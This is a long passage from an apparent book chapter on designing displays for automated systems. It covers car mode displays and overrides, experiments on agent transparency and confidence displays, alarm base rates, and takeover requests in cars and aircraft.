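A driver can also take over part of the driving while the system stays on. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page in Tesla's Model S manual, describes a system that steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary streets while the driver supervises. It lists three ways to cancel the system: pressing the brake, pressing the right scroll button, and steering by hand. Pressing the accelerator is not on the list, and Tesla suggests pressing it lightly if the car hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light.

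Pressing the accelerator in Tesla's Model 3 overrides ordinary cruise control without switching it off. When the driver releases the pedal, the car returns to the set speed, as Degani's car did.

The certification rule for aircraft autopilots also covers overrides, requiring that neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle create a hazard when a pilot overrides it by force. An override also needs a clear indication, because pilots may expect, as the Asiana pilot did, that the autothrottle will resume afterwards, as a Tesla's cruise control does.

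A fatal crash in June 2026 has drawn attention to overrides in cars. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) describes a Tesla Model 3 travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, on a clear, dry evening. The street ends at a junction where traffic has to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, killing a person inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, and data from the car showed that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

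The driver had said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). This is compatible with the NTSB's finding, because the system can be engaged while the driver controls the speed. Knowing that a car was in "self-driving mode" therefore does not establish who was controlling what.

News reports have not always distinguished between disabling a system and overriding it. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (2026) wrote that the acceleration had disabled the system, but the NTSB wrote only that the driver overrode it. The difference matters because a disabled system stays off until somebody restarts it, while an overridden one may resume when the driver releases the accelerator.

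The NTSB published these facts on 15 July as preliminary information. It did not say what the display showed, how long the pedal was down, whether the car was still steering, or why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver has been charged with manslaughter and, Campbell reports, says he had passed out. If that is true, no mode indicator could have helped him, so the crash is not evidence that drivers misunderstand overrides. It does show that investigators need to know more than whether a system was on, and drivers need the same information while driving.

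Tesla's cruise control has a message for this state. Tessie's *APP_w216_driverOverriding*, an entry in a third-party list of Tesla alerts, gives the wording as "Cruise control will not brake", followed by a note that the driver is pressing the accelerator. The message is good because it describes the effect and the cause instead of naming a mode. But it appears only after the driver has pressed the pedal for at least ten seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time.

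### Redesigning a steering wheel icon

The Model Y version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a steering wheel icon that is grey when the system is available and blue when it is "engaged and actively controlling" the car. An engaged system is usually also controlling the car, but during an override it is engaged while the driver controls the speed.

Such an icon fails the display test if it stays blue whenever the system is engaged, because when traffic stops ahead, the car brakes in only one of the two blue states. The table shows a possible replacement, with 50 km/h as the set speed.

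| State | Old icon | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Everything off | Grey wheel | Steering: YOU. Speed: YOU |
| Cruise control only | Grey wheel | Steering: YOU. Speed: CAR, 50 |
| Steering and speed control on | Blue wheel | Steering: CAR. Speed: CAR, 50 |
| As above, with the driver pressing the accelerator | Blue wheel | Steering: CAR. Speed: YOU, car will not brake. Returns to 50 |

The first change splits the icon into one for steering and one for speed, like the separate columns of the flight mode annunciator. This is needed because the car may control one while the driver controls the other. Separate icons also help a driver who has pressed the button in somebody else's car tell whether it turned on cruise control or full assistance.

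The second replaces colour with the words "you" and "car". Drivers do not have to learn what these words mean, and the words show who is driving, which "assist" does not make clear. Colour can still support the words, but some drivers cannot distinguish the colours, and Dönmez Özkan and colleagues note that colours can mean different things in different cultures.

The third adds the effects of an override. "Car will not brake" appears as soon as the driver presses the pedal, because the risk begins then. "Returns to 50" shows what will happen when she lifts her foot. Degani could have seen this information for ten miles.

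When one half of the display changes, a box appears around that half for ten seconds. Flashing the whole display would require the driver to read both halves to find the change.

The last decision is when to use sound and touch. Pressing the accelerator should not trigger a sound, because drivers do it often and usually know they are doing it. Tessie classes even the ten-second alert as common. The car should chime when its automatic steering or speed control stops, because the driver then has to act.

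Degani had released the accelerator when his car surprised him, and he was looking at a curve, not the dashboard. A short vibration in the seat when the car resumed control of its speed might have made him brake sooner. The seat is a better place for the vibration than the steering wheel, where results were poor. To avoid annoying drivers, the manufacturer could use it only after overrides of more than a minute or so, and would have to find the right threshold by testing.

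The manufacturer could also cancel the stored speed after a long override and announce that the driver now controls the speed. The car would then keep slowing when she lifted her foot off the accelerator on the exit ramp, and she would not need the vibration.

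## Showing plans, reasons and predictions

A mode display shows which rules a system is following. An operator who supervises a planning system must also judge whether a particular plan is good, and the mode is little help with that. Designers can show her the reasons for the plan and its predicted outcome, as recommended in Chen's transparency model. In most experiments, showing reasons has helped operators spot bad advice. Showing predictions and further details has helped in some experiments and done harm in others.

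### The usual experiment

A participant directs several uncrewed vehicles in a simulation and accepts or rejects each recommendation from a planning program, which the researchers call an agent. The researchers vary how much the display shows. The plainest version gives only the plan, the next adds the agent's reasons, and fuller ones add predicted outcomes, uncertainty or some other detail.

The agent in a study must sometimes give bad advice, or participants could get a perfect score by accepting everything. Researchers also need to count both how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, because a display that makes people suspicious of every plan would lead them to reject more of both.

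### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant was given eight missions with each of three displays. For every mission, the agent offered a recommended plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because the agent lacked information, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence. Participants had received this information in messages, mixed with irrelevant ones, so they could find the error by comparing the plan with the messages.

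The plainest display showed only a short description of the plan. The second added a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic, which showed how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had influenced the recommendation. The third marked uncertain items by making their symbols partly transparent, and added sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the gains between displays, from which the remaining figures in this table follow.

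| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Correct decisions per eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

With the plan alone, participants did barely better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have been right five times out of eight. Showing reasons helped them judge both good and bad plans. Showing uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good plans, but it made them considerably better at rejecting bad ones. The warnings did not simply make them suspicious, because they would then have rejected more good plans too.

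Participants decided as quickly with the fullest display as with the plainest, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed a higher workload. They trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display, although the agent was wrong equally often with both.

This is the best evidence for showing operators more, but the conditions were favourable. The information in the explanations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A real system may choose a bad plan because it has misread a sensor, and the reasons it gives will then contain the same mistake. The participants also had the information that the system was missing, like the ship's operator who can see the divers' flag. An operator whose ship has failed to detect a fishing boat in the dark may not have that information.

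The agent was also wrong far more often than an operator would tolerate at work. Suppose it were wrong only once in twenty missions, and people still accepted good plans and rejected bad ones at the same rates as in the experiment. With the fullest display, they would make the right choice 89% of the time, whereas accepting every plan would be right 95% of the time. Their checking would therefore do more harm than good unless accepting a bad plan was much worse than rejecting a good one. People would probably reject fewer plans from a more reliable agent, but they might also look less carefully for its mistakes.

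### Rerouting a convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues found that one extra detail could undo most of the benefit of giving a reason. Participants supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the route, such as dense fog, and messages from command reported whether each hazard was real or had cleared. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour.

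RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions. Six were wrong, because command had reported that the original route was clear. Participants also had to watch camera pictures for threats and answer questions from command. The researchers recruited 76 people, and 60 finished. Of the other 16, three fell asleep and most of the rest left because of equipment faults.

Each participant used one of three displays throughout. The first showed only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second added the reason, for example dense fog in the area. The third also showed the age of the report, such as one hour or six hours.

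| Average result | Plan only | Plan and reason | Plan, reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability, on a scale from 8 to 56 | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

People accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions when they saw the reason along with the plan as when they saw the plan alone. This is what one would expect if they used the reason to look for a contradiction. Someone who reads that RoboLeader suggests a detour to avoid fog can check whether command has mentioned fog, without first having to work out what the detour is meant to avoid, as she would if she saw only the plan.

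When the display also gave the report's age, participants accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues attribute this to information overload and ambiguity, but the overload explanation is weak. Participants with the fullest display rated their workload slightly lower than those who saw only the reason, and eye measurements showed no sign of extra effort. These participants also answered questions about the convoy's surroundings better, which would be unlikely if they were overloaded.

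Ambiguity seems more likely. A participant who learns that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether fog lasts four hours, and whether command's message is more recent. Because the display didn't show what the report's age implied, she may well have gone along with the agent.

Participants had also been told that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so a cautious person might have accepted an unnecessary detour deliberately. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, six of them with the plan-only display. The researchers interpret such behaviour as *complacency*, meaning that the operator follows the automation without checking it properly, but some of it may have been caution. Caution doesn't explain the differences between the displays, since everybody received the same instruction.

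Participants made the fewest mistakes with the display that gave the reason, but they rated it significantly less usable than either of the other displays. They also trusted it least, though the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the fullest display. A manufacturer that relied on the questionnaire would have removed the reason or added the age of the report.

In a second experiment, described in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) also gave participants information about the alternative route. Whichever display they used, participants rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions than in the first experiment. Adding the reason for a suggestion barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Adding the age of the report again appeared to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster.

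Operators apparently need an explanation less when they can compare the options themselves. Wright found that extra information about the route made no difference to complacency, trust or situation awareness among people who saw the agent's reason. Route information and reasons may therefore partly substitute for each other. A designer who can show the hazards on both routes might do that first, because the hazards remain useful when the agent's reasoning is faulty. However, the comparison is between two separate experiments, and individual differences between participants, such as spatial ability, strongly influenced the results of the second.

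### Do predictions help?

Neither experiment tested predictions on their own. RoboLeader's third display showed the age of a report, and Mercado's third display showed uncertainty. There is less evidence on predicted outcomes, and it comes from other tasks.

Two experiments used the supply-carrying infantry robot whose displays illustrated the difficulty of keeping Chen's levels apart. Participants watched the robot travel along a route and answered questions about what it was doing and why, but they did not approve or reject its plans. In the first experiment, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students each saw one of three displays: the robot's status alone, its status and the reasons for its behaviour, or both plus predictions and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered. Trust rose over the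 session only in the group that saw reasons without predictions.

Bhaskara describes a 2016 experiment in which Selkowitz and colleagues added predictions and uncertainty to a robot's display in separate steps. When the robot met an obstacle, one, two or three red blocks showed its predicted use of resources. People who saw these predictions gave better answers about the robot's reasoning and what would happen next than people who saw only reasons. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, with a half-transparent block for resources the robot might need, but people who used it did not do significantly better than any other group.

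This may explain why Boyce found nothing, since the fullest display in that experiment also combined predictions with uncertainty. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and the benefit Selkowitz found was small and limited to participants' understanding of the robot. Better understanding may lead to better decisions, but the experiment could not test this because participants had no decisions to make.

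In a route-planning experiment that Wright and others published in 2015, adding predictions to a display made decisions worse. Participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints, choosing among three routes each time and trying to save fuel and battery power. They used less fuel when the display explained the resources each route would use than when it only marked them in colour. When a graph also predicted how each choice would affect the whole mission, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone. They spent longer at each checkpoint with either of the fuller displays than with the colour-only one. Battery use did not differ, and in a simpler version without the robot, the displays made no difference.

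The graph may have done harm because it repeated information about the routes in a form that was harder to use, but the cause is unclear. A prediction can save the operator a calculation, such as how close two ships will pass, but it can also give her another chart to interpret.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects even when people had a decision to make. *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, a 2016 study of another display for managing uncrewed vehicles, found that usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, but performance improved. Mercado's participants found the display with uncertainty no less usable than the one with reasons. The wording may matter, because in Bhaskara's account of the 2016 study, the agent stated both what it was uncertain about and what it had assumed instead, for example that a search would end quickly. This information is useful, but it gives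 the operator two things to evaluate.

### Valves and planning agents

Much automation never recommends a plan but only adjusts a single piece of equipment, such as a valve or a pump, and operators may not notice that it is acting. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies in nuclear plant simulators. Transparency helped operators when it revealed component-level automation, but the third study, which used displays for an agent, gave a different result. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy for hidden automation in components, but warn developers against assuming that it works as well for agents.

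The 737 MAX had hidden automation. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites emails between the developers and the regulator which show that the developers intended MCAS to work without the pilots noticing it.

Designers can describe a component like this with a few values: whether its controller is active, its target, and what it is doing to the equipment. Operators can often check these values against another instrument. An agent, by contrast, weighs several goals and may change its plan halfway, so designers have to choose what to show and may choose badly. This would explain the difference between the nuclear studies, although three studies are too few to establish it.

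Idaho National Laboratory has been developing a support system for nuclear plants that diagnoses faults and recommends responses but leaves the actions to the operators. Such a system is more like RoboLeader than a valve controller, so its designers cannot rely on the encouraging results for components.

### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers who have reviewed experiments on transparency have reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found benefits. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a favourable trend that varied with the task and outcome. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi found no reliable average gain.

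Such disagreement is possible because the experiments give different answers depending on which displays and outcomes one compares. The next table shows how much the answers vary in Wright's first experiment. It gives the results as *effect sizes*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The values are calculated from the published averages, and a positive number means fewer mistakes or more trust than with the plan-only display.

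| Added to the plan | Avoiding wrong suggestions | All decisions | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Reason and age of report | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

One experiment can support three different conclusions about showing reasons, depending on what a reviewer compares and measures. Reasons have a very large benefit when the measure is whether they help people avoid wrong advice. Comparing the fullest display with the plainest sounds like a fair test of transparency, but it shows a small benefit. If the outcome is trust, adding the reason alone counts as a loss, although a drop in trust is appropriate when a third of the advice is wrong.

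The same word also covers different displays. Beyond reasons, three of the first five experiments that Bhaskara reviewed added a prediction, one added uncertainty and one added the age of a report. Skraaning and colleagues found that even designs based on Chen's model differed in which information they put at each level, including designs from the laboratory that had developed the model. They thought it was too early to say that the model had been applied consistently or that it predicted how well people would perform. An average effect across such displays does not estimate the effect of any one of them.

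The studies also set different tasks. Mercado's participants chose between plans, Boyce's answered questions, and the 34 ship's navigators in van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* interpreted information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. Navigators already know about traffic and the collision rules, so they may need quite a different amount of explanation from students who have just had an hour and a half of training and know little beyond what the display shows.

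Experiments also differ in whether the extra information comes with a recommendation. In most, it does, so participants might be using the information to check the agent or to decide for themselves. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of additional information from that of a recommendation. A review that mixes these designs combines two different uses of the same display.

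Finally, many of the experiments were small. With 20 people in each group, as in Wright's experiment, a difference of less than about two-thirds of a standard deviation will usually not be statistically significant. Several small experiments could all miss a moderate benefit, and a reviewer who counted significant results would then wrongly conclude that there was none. A meta-analysis avoids that mistake by pooling the data, but ten studies will not produce a precise average if the true effects range from helpful to harmful.

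Showing reasons can still help operators, even though it brings no reliable average gain. The favourable results are strongest where the operator has to accept or reject a recommendation, the advice is often wrong, and she has information that the agent lacks. They are weaker for situation awareness: Skraaning and colleagues found small effects in one study and none in another, and several more did not measure it. A designer whose system resembles Mercado's should give more weight to Mercado's experiment than to an average that includes studies of people watching a robot.

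### What to show, and when

When an operator has to approve a plan, the best-supported option is to display the reason beside it automatically. The reason should name the particular fact that led to the plan, such as fog, so that the operator can compare it with her other information. She can't do this with a general reason such as "optimised for safety".

Designers should justify each prediction they show. The ship's predicted passing distance is worth showing because it is what the operator wants to know. Designers should be more wary of a prediction that she has to combine with several others, like the graph in the fuel experiment. If they want to show both predictions and their uncertainty, they should test each addition separately, since Selkowitz's experiment suggests that adding uncertainty can cancel the benefit of adding predictions.

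Details such as the age of a report need an interpretation. RoboLeader's fullest message amounted to this:

> Change of route recommended. Dense fog in area. Report: 4 hours old.

A better version might be:

> Change of route recommended. Dense fog reported 4 hours ago. Later messages from command not taken into account.

The operator learns from the new sentence why the age matters and where to look for a mistake. RoboLeader's wrong suggestions all conflicted with messages from command, so the sentence would have pointed participants to the right place. Nobody has tested this wording. People might soon stop reading it if it appeared with every suggestion, so the software could show it only when command had sent a message about the same area.

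Operators who are only monitoring have less use for a constant stream of reasons. A sensible default is to show them a brief view of the current action and its expected result, and to add the reason when the system departs from its earlier plan. The evidence for this recommendation is weak, because the experiments with the infantry robot measured what people understood, not whether they intervened at the right time.

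Letting operators choose how much information they see does not appear to improve their decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that those who could select the level of transparency were no more accurate than those with a fixed level. Operators have little reason to ask for an explanation when a plan looks fine, yet bad plans that look fine are the ones they most need to question. Designers should therefore decide what appears by default, and can leave further details behind a button.

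Time pressure may change what operators should see first. In 2017 Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested Chen's suggestion of leaving out the reasoning when the operator is in a hurry. Wright's convoy experiments cannot settle the question, because the simulation paused while participants decided. On the cargo ship, an operator with four minutes has time to read the reason for a planned turn. With only 20 seconds, she should see the planned track and passing distance first, followed by a reason short enough to read at a glance.

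## Showing confidence and limits, and handing over control

An operator who has only 20 seconds to act should already have some information. Before using the system, she should learn its standing limits, for example that a car's automatic steering needs visible lane markings. While the system is working normally, seeing its confidence in its output might help her. She needs a warning when a problem begins to develop, and a *takeover request*, a signal to resume control, once the system can no longer continue.

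Operators need to know a system's standing limits in advance, because confidence displays, warnings and takeover requests all depend on the system detecting the problem. A car that fails to detect a stopped lorry will not lower its confidence, sound a warning or request a takeover, so the driver has to know already that it sometimes misses stopped vehicles.

### What makes a confidence figure calibrated

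A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the occasions when a system reports 80% confidence, it should be right on about 80%. To check this, engineers group past outputs by their stated confidence and count the correct ones, as in this invented example:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 18 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |

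Engineers often summarise the gaps as an average weighted by the number of cases, called the *expected calibration error*. Here it is 10 points. This system's worst feature is that it overstates its confidence most when the operator is most likely to accept its output, and the average does not show this.

Confidence figures need to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong, as well as being calibrated. A system that is right three times out of four could display "75%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help operators tell good advice from bad.

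Calibration is hard to establish for very reliable systems. If a system is right 90% of the time, chance alone could easily produce anything from 84 to 96 correct answers in 100 cases. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, engineers need about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. A camera system calibrated on dry roads may be overconfident in snow, so the operator still needs to know its standing limits.

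### When confidence information helps

The best-known success comes from McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of aircraft icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite responses from the pilot, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid that diagnosed icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence, which changed from case to case.

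The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a less encouraging experiment. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of a program that recommended the right one 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the program also rated its confidence in the recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students had learned in training that the ratings meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the program was right at those rates.

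The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, although the students did use them. When the program was only somewhat confident, the students took longer and rejected more of its advice, including good advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The same experiment compared a plain display with a fuller one that showed which conditions the program had considered and how it had scored each vehicle. With the fuller display, students accepted good advice more often but were no better at rejecting bad advice, even though the display exposed the program's mistakes. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. In Mercado's experiment with uncrewed vehicles, by contrast, showing reasons had improved both kinds of decision.

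Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between the pilots and the students. In the icing study, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. The table shows how often an operator would choose correctly if half the advice had high confidence, there were only two options, and she had no other way of checking.

| Operator's rule | Icing aid | Vehicle program |
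|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 57% | 75% |
| Reject advice with low confidence | 82% | 65% |

Pilots could use the icing aid's confidence to decide when to do the opposite of what it recommended. Some reported following this rule, although it made them occasionally reject good advice. The students could not use such a rule, because even "somewhat confident" advice was more often right than wrong. They could use the label only as a prompt to check more carefully, and the extra time they spent did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

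This also weakens the icing result as an argument for confidence displays. If an aid choosing between two options is right only a quarter of the time, its designers should make it recommend the other option, or nothing, which would leave less for the confidence display to correct.

Another difference between the studies is that the pilots had to fly while they decided, whereas the students had a single task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when they are too busy to check the advice. This is plausible but untested in their task. In the meantime, designers can work out what an operator should do differently at each level of confidence, because a display that shouldn't change what she does only gives her more to read.

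### Showing how close the limit is

Confidence is an estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. A driver may also want to know how close the system is to its limits. In 2007, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee used a driving simulator to test a display that showed this for adaptive cruise control. It combined the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed and the time to collision in one graphic, which changed shape as the situation developed.

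How close an automated system is to its limit can be simple to calculate. A car closing at speed *v* on another car at distance *d* has to brake at *v*²/(2*d*) to avoid hitting it, if the other car keeps a steady speed. Suppose the cruise control can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, and the car is closing at 10 metres per second. At 25 metres it has to brake at 2 metres per second squared, two-thirds of the available deceleration. At 15 metres it has to brake at 3.3, which is more than the cruise control can provide, so the driver has to brake herself.

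In traffic, drivers who had Seppelt and Lee's display often switched off the cruise control before it reached its limit. When the car ahead braked too hard for the system, they responded faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. But the comparison group had no such display, so the experiment could not show that continuous feedback is better than a warning. Seppelt and Lee compared the two in a later experiment, published in 2019, and continuous feedback again had better results.

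A driver who gets only a warning learns nothing about the system until it reaches the warning threshold, and by then she has to act. With continuous feedback, she can see ordinary traffic use some of the braking reserve and learn where the limit is without reaching it. A display without a threshold also can't give a false alarm.

Continuous feedback, however, has to be visible to a driver who should be looking at the road. It also depends on the quality of its data. The other failure Seppelt and Lee studied was a sensor that stopped working in rain, but drivers using cruise control benefited most clearly in traffic. A sensor that no longer detects the car ahead cannot measure the distance to it. Continuous feedback is therefore best for limits the system can measure, such as braking force, fuel or battery charge.

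### Why most alarms are false

Most systems also have warnings, because operators do not watch a display all the time. Even a fairly accurate warning will usually be wrong if the event is rare. Suppose that a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 one-minute intervals. The alarm detects 95% of failures, and it also sounds in 5% of the intervals in which nothing is wrong. In 100,000 intervals, the operator would get:

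| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No failure | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 1.9%) are correct. The operator hears about three false alarms an hour, while a real failure occurs about once every 17 hours.

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if an alarm system caught every failure, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Designers can usually achieve that only by raising the threshold, which makes the system miss more failures or sound the alarm later.

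An operator who has checked fifty alarms and found nothing will probably finish what she is doing before checking the next one. Human factors researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, leaving the system alone when no alarm sounds. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed failures mainly reduce reliance. An operator may reasonably respond slowly to this alarm but still rely on the system when the alarm is silent, since it misses only five failures in 100,000 intervals.

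An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time can still be worth checking if the time and disruption of checking are less than 1.9% as bad as the loss it might prevent. A two-second look at a screen is easily worth it if it might prevent a collision, but shutting down a factory to check may not be. Designers can therefore make a poor alarm more useful by showing the evidence beside it, such as the camera picture that triggered it, so that operators can check it faster.

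They can also split the alarm into levels of urgency. Suppose a higher threshold catches 70 of the 100 failures and produces only 100 false alarms. The system could sound an urgent alarm above that threshold and show a milder caution for everything else that would have triggered the original alarm.

| Alert | Real failures | False alarms | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alarm | 70 | 100 | 41% |
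| Caution | 25 | 4,895 | 0.5% |

The operator now has good reason to respond to the urgent alarm at once. But 25 real failures remain among nearly 5,000 cautions, and she will probably learn to ignore cautions. Grading sorts the alarms but doesn't improve the sensors. It is most useful when a problem usually develops slowly enough to pass through the caution stage before triggering the urgent alarm.

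Wiczorek and Manzey (2014, cited in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft) found benefits from graded alarms, with levels such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", for people who were doing another task at the same time. Bartlett and McCarley gave people percentages and odds in a simpler task, sorting pictures by colour, and found no improvement. The difference fits the idea that grading mainly helps a busy person decide what to look at first.

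### Asking the operator to take over

An operator needs more time to respond to a takeover request than to a warning that only requires her to look, because she must also act. In a simulator study that Eriksson and Stanton published in 2017, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Those who had been reading were generally slower, and their times varied more. Even after taking the wheel, drivers may need time to drive well. Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

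Designers who plan for the average driver will therefore leave many people too little time. The request should tell the operator that she has to take control, how long she has, and what the problem is. It should also indicate what the system will do if she does nothing. For example, a car might display:

> Take over: steering and speed. Road works ahead. Car will start to stop in 10 seconds.

A sound or vibration has to accompany the text, because the driver may be looking elsewhere. Once she responds, the display should confirm that she has control. Otherwise she may think that touching the wheel was enough to take control.

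UN Regulation 157 makes some of this law for cars with automated lane keeping. These cars drive themselves on motorways, at up to 130 km/h under the amended rules. The driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. After the system issues a request to take over, it must keep driving. If the driver does not respond, it must escalate the request within four seconds and add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. It may begin an emergency stop (a *minimum risk manoeuvre*) no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car then slows down with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

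When the system can anticipate an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a takeover early enough to stop the car beforehand. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking, so the system must make the request at least 524 metres before the motorway ends.

Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed a ten-second deadline. The regulation requires the car to have a fallback for such cases, which is better than assuming that everyone will respond in time. But a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

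The UN prepared rules for adoption in 2026 that cover many more kinds of automated driving system. They rely heavily on a *safety case*, the manufacturer's structured, evidence-based argument that its system is safe. A manufacturer that expects people to take over would have to justify how much time it gives them. The same amount of time is unlikely to suit both a driver glancing at a map and a passenger who has been asleep.

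### Suggesting a handover or imposing it

Systems can also transfer control when nothing has failed, for instance to relieve an overloaded pilot. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested whether the pilot or the software should make that decision in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: tracking a target, answering radio calls, watching lights and managing fuel. The software could take over a task when it estimated that a pilot had too much to do, and hand it back when it estimated that the pilot had too little.

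In the voluntary condition, the software suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the pilot decided whether to press it. In the forced condition, the software made the change itself and the pilot could not overrule it. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. The researchers paused the task to test what the pilots perceived, understood and expected next.

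| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

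Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers, and they advise against showing the panel in busy phases of flight. The results support the advice about handovers much better than the advice about the panel. Pilots understood the situation better and did better on the radio task when they made the handover decision themselves, although they scored somewhat lower on perception.

Part of the gain in comprehension may have arisen because one question asked which tasks the software had been doing, which a pilot who had pressed the switches would remember. But remembering this is also a practical advantage of voluntary handovers, since a pilot who has to confirm a change is unlikely to miss it.

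The report's summary states that the panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, but the averages show that multitasking was more efficient with the panel. For the analysis, the researchers had reversed the sign of that measure so that a higher number meant more workload, and they may have overlooked this when they interpreted a combined score. With the panel, pilots were also much better at predicting what would happen next, and their own workload ratings hardly changed. Comprehension was lower with the panel, but mainly when the software forced the handovers. The panel also let pilots adjust how the software made its decisions, so the study did not test the effect of information alone.

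The researchers interpret the pilots' eye movements as a sign of trust. While the software managed the fuel, pilots spent 12% to 14% of their looking time on that task in the voluntary sessions and 18% to 33% in the forced ones. However, the automation performed at only about 80%, so pilots who looked less did not necessarily have better-calibrated trust. Their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two kinds of session.

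None of these handovers followed a failure. A system that has lost its sensors cannot keep control while it waits for the operator to agree to take over. It is sensible to let the operator decide on transfers made only for convenience, and to use a countdown and a safe fallback when the system has reached a limit.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

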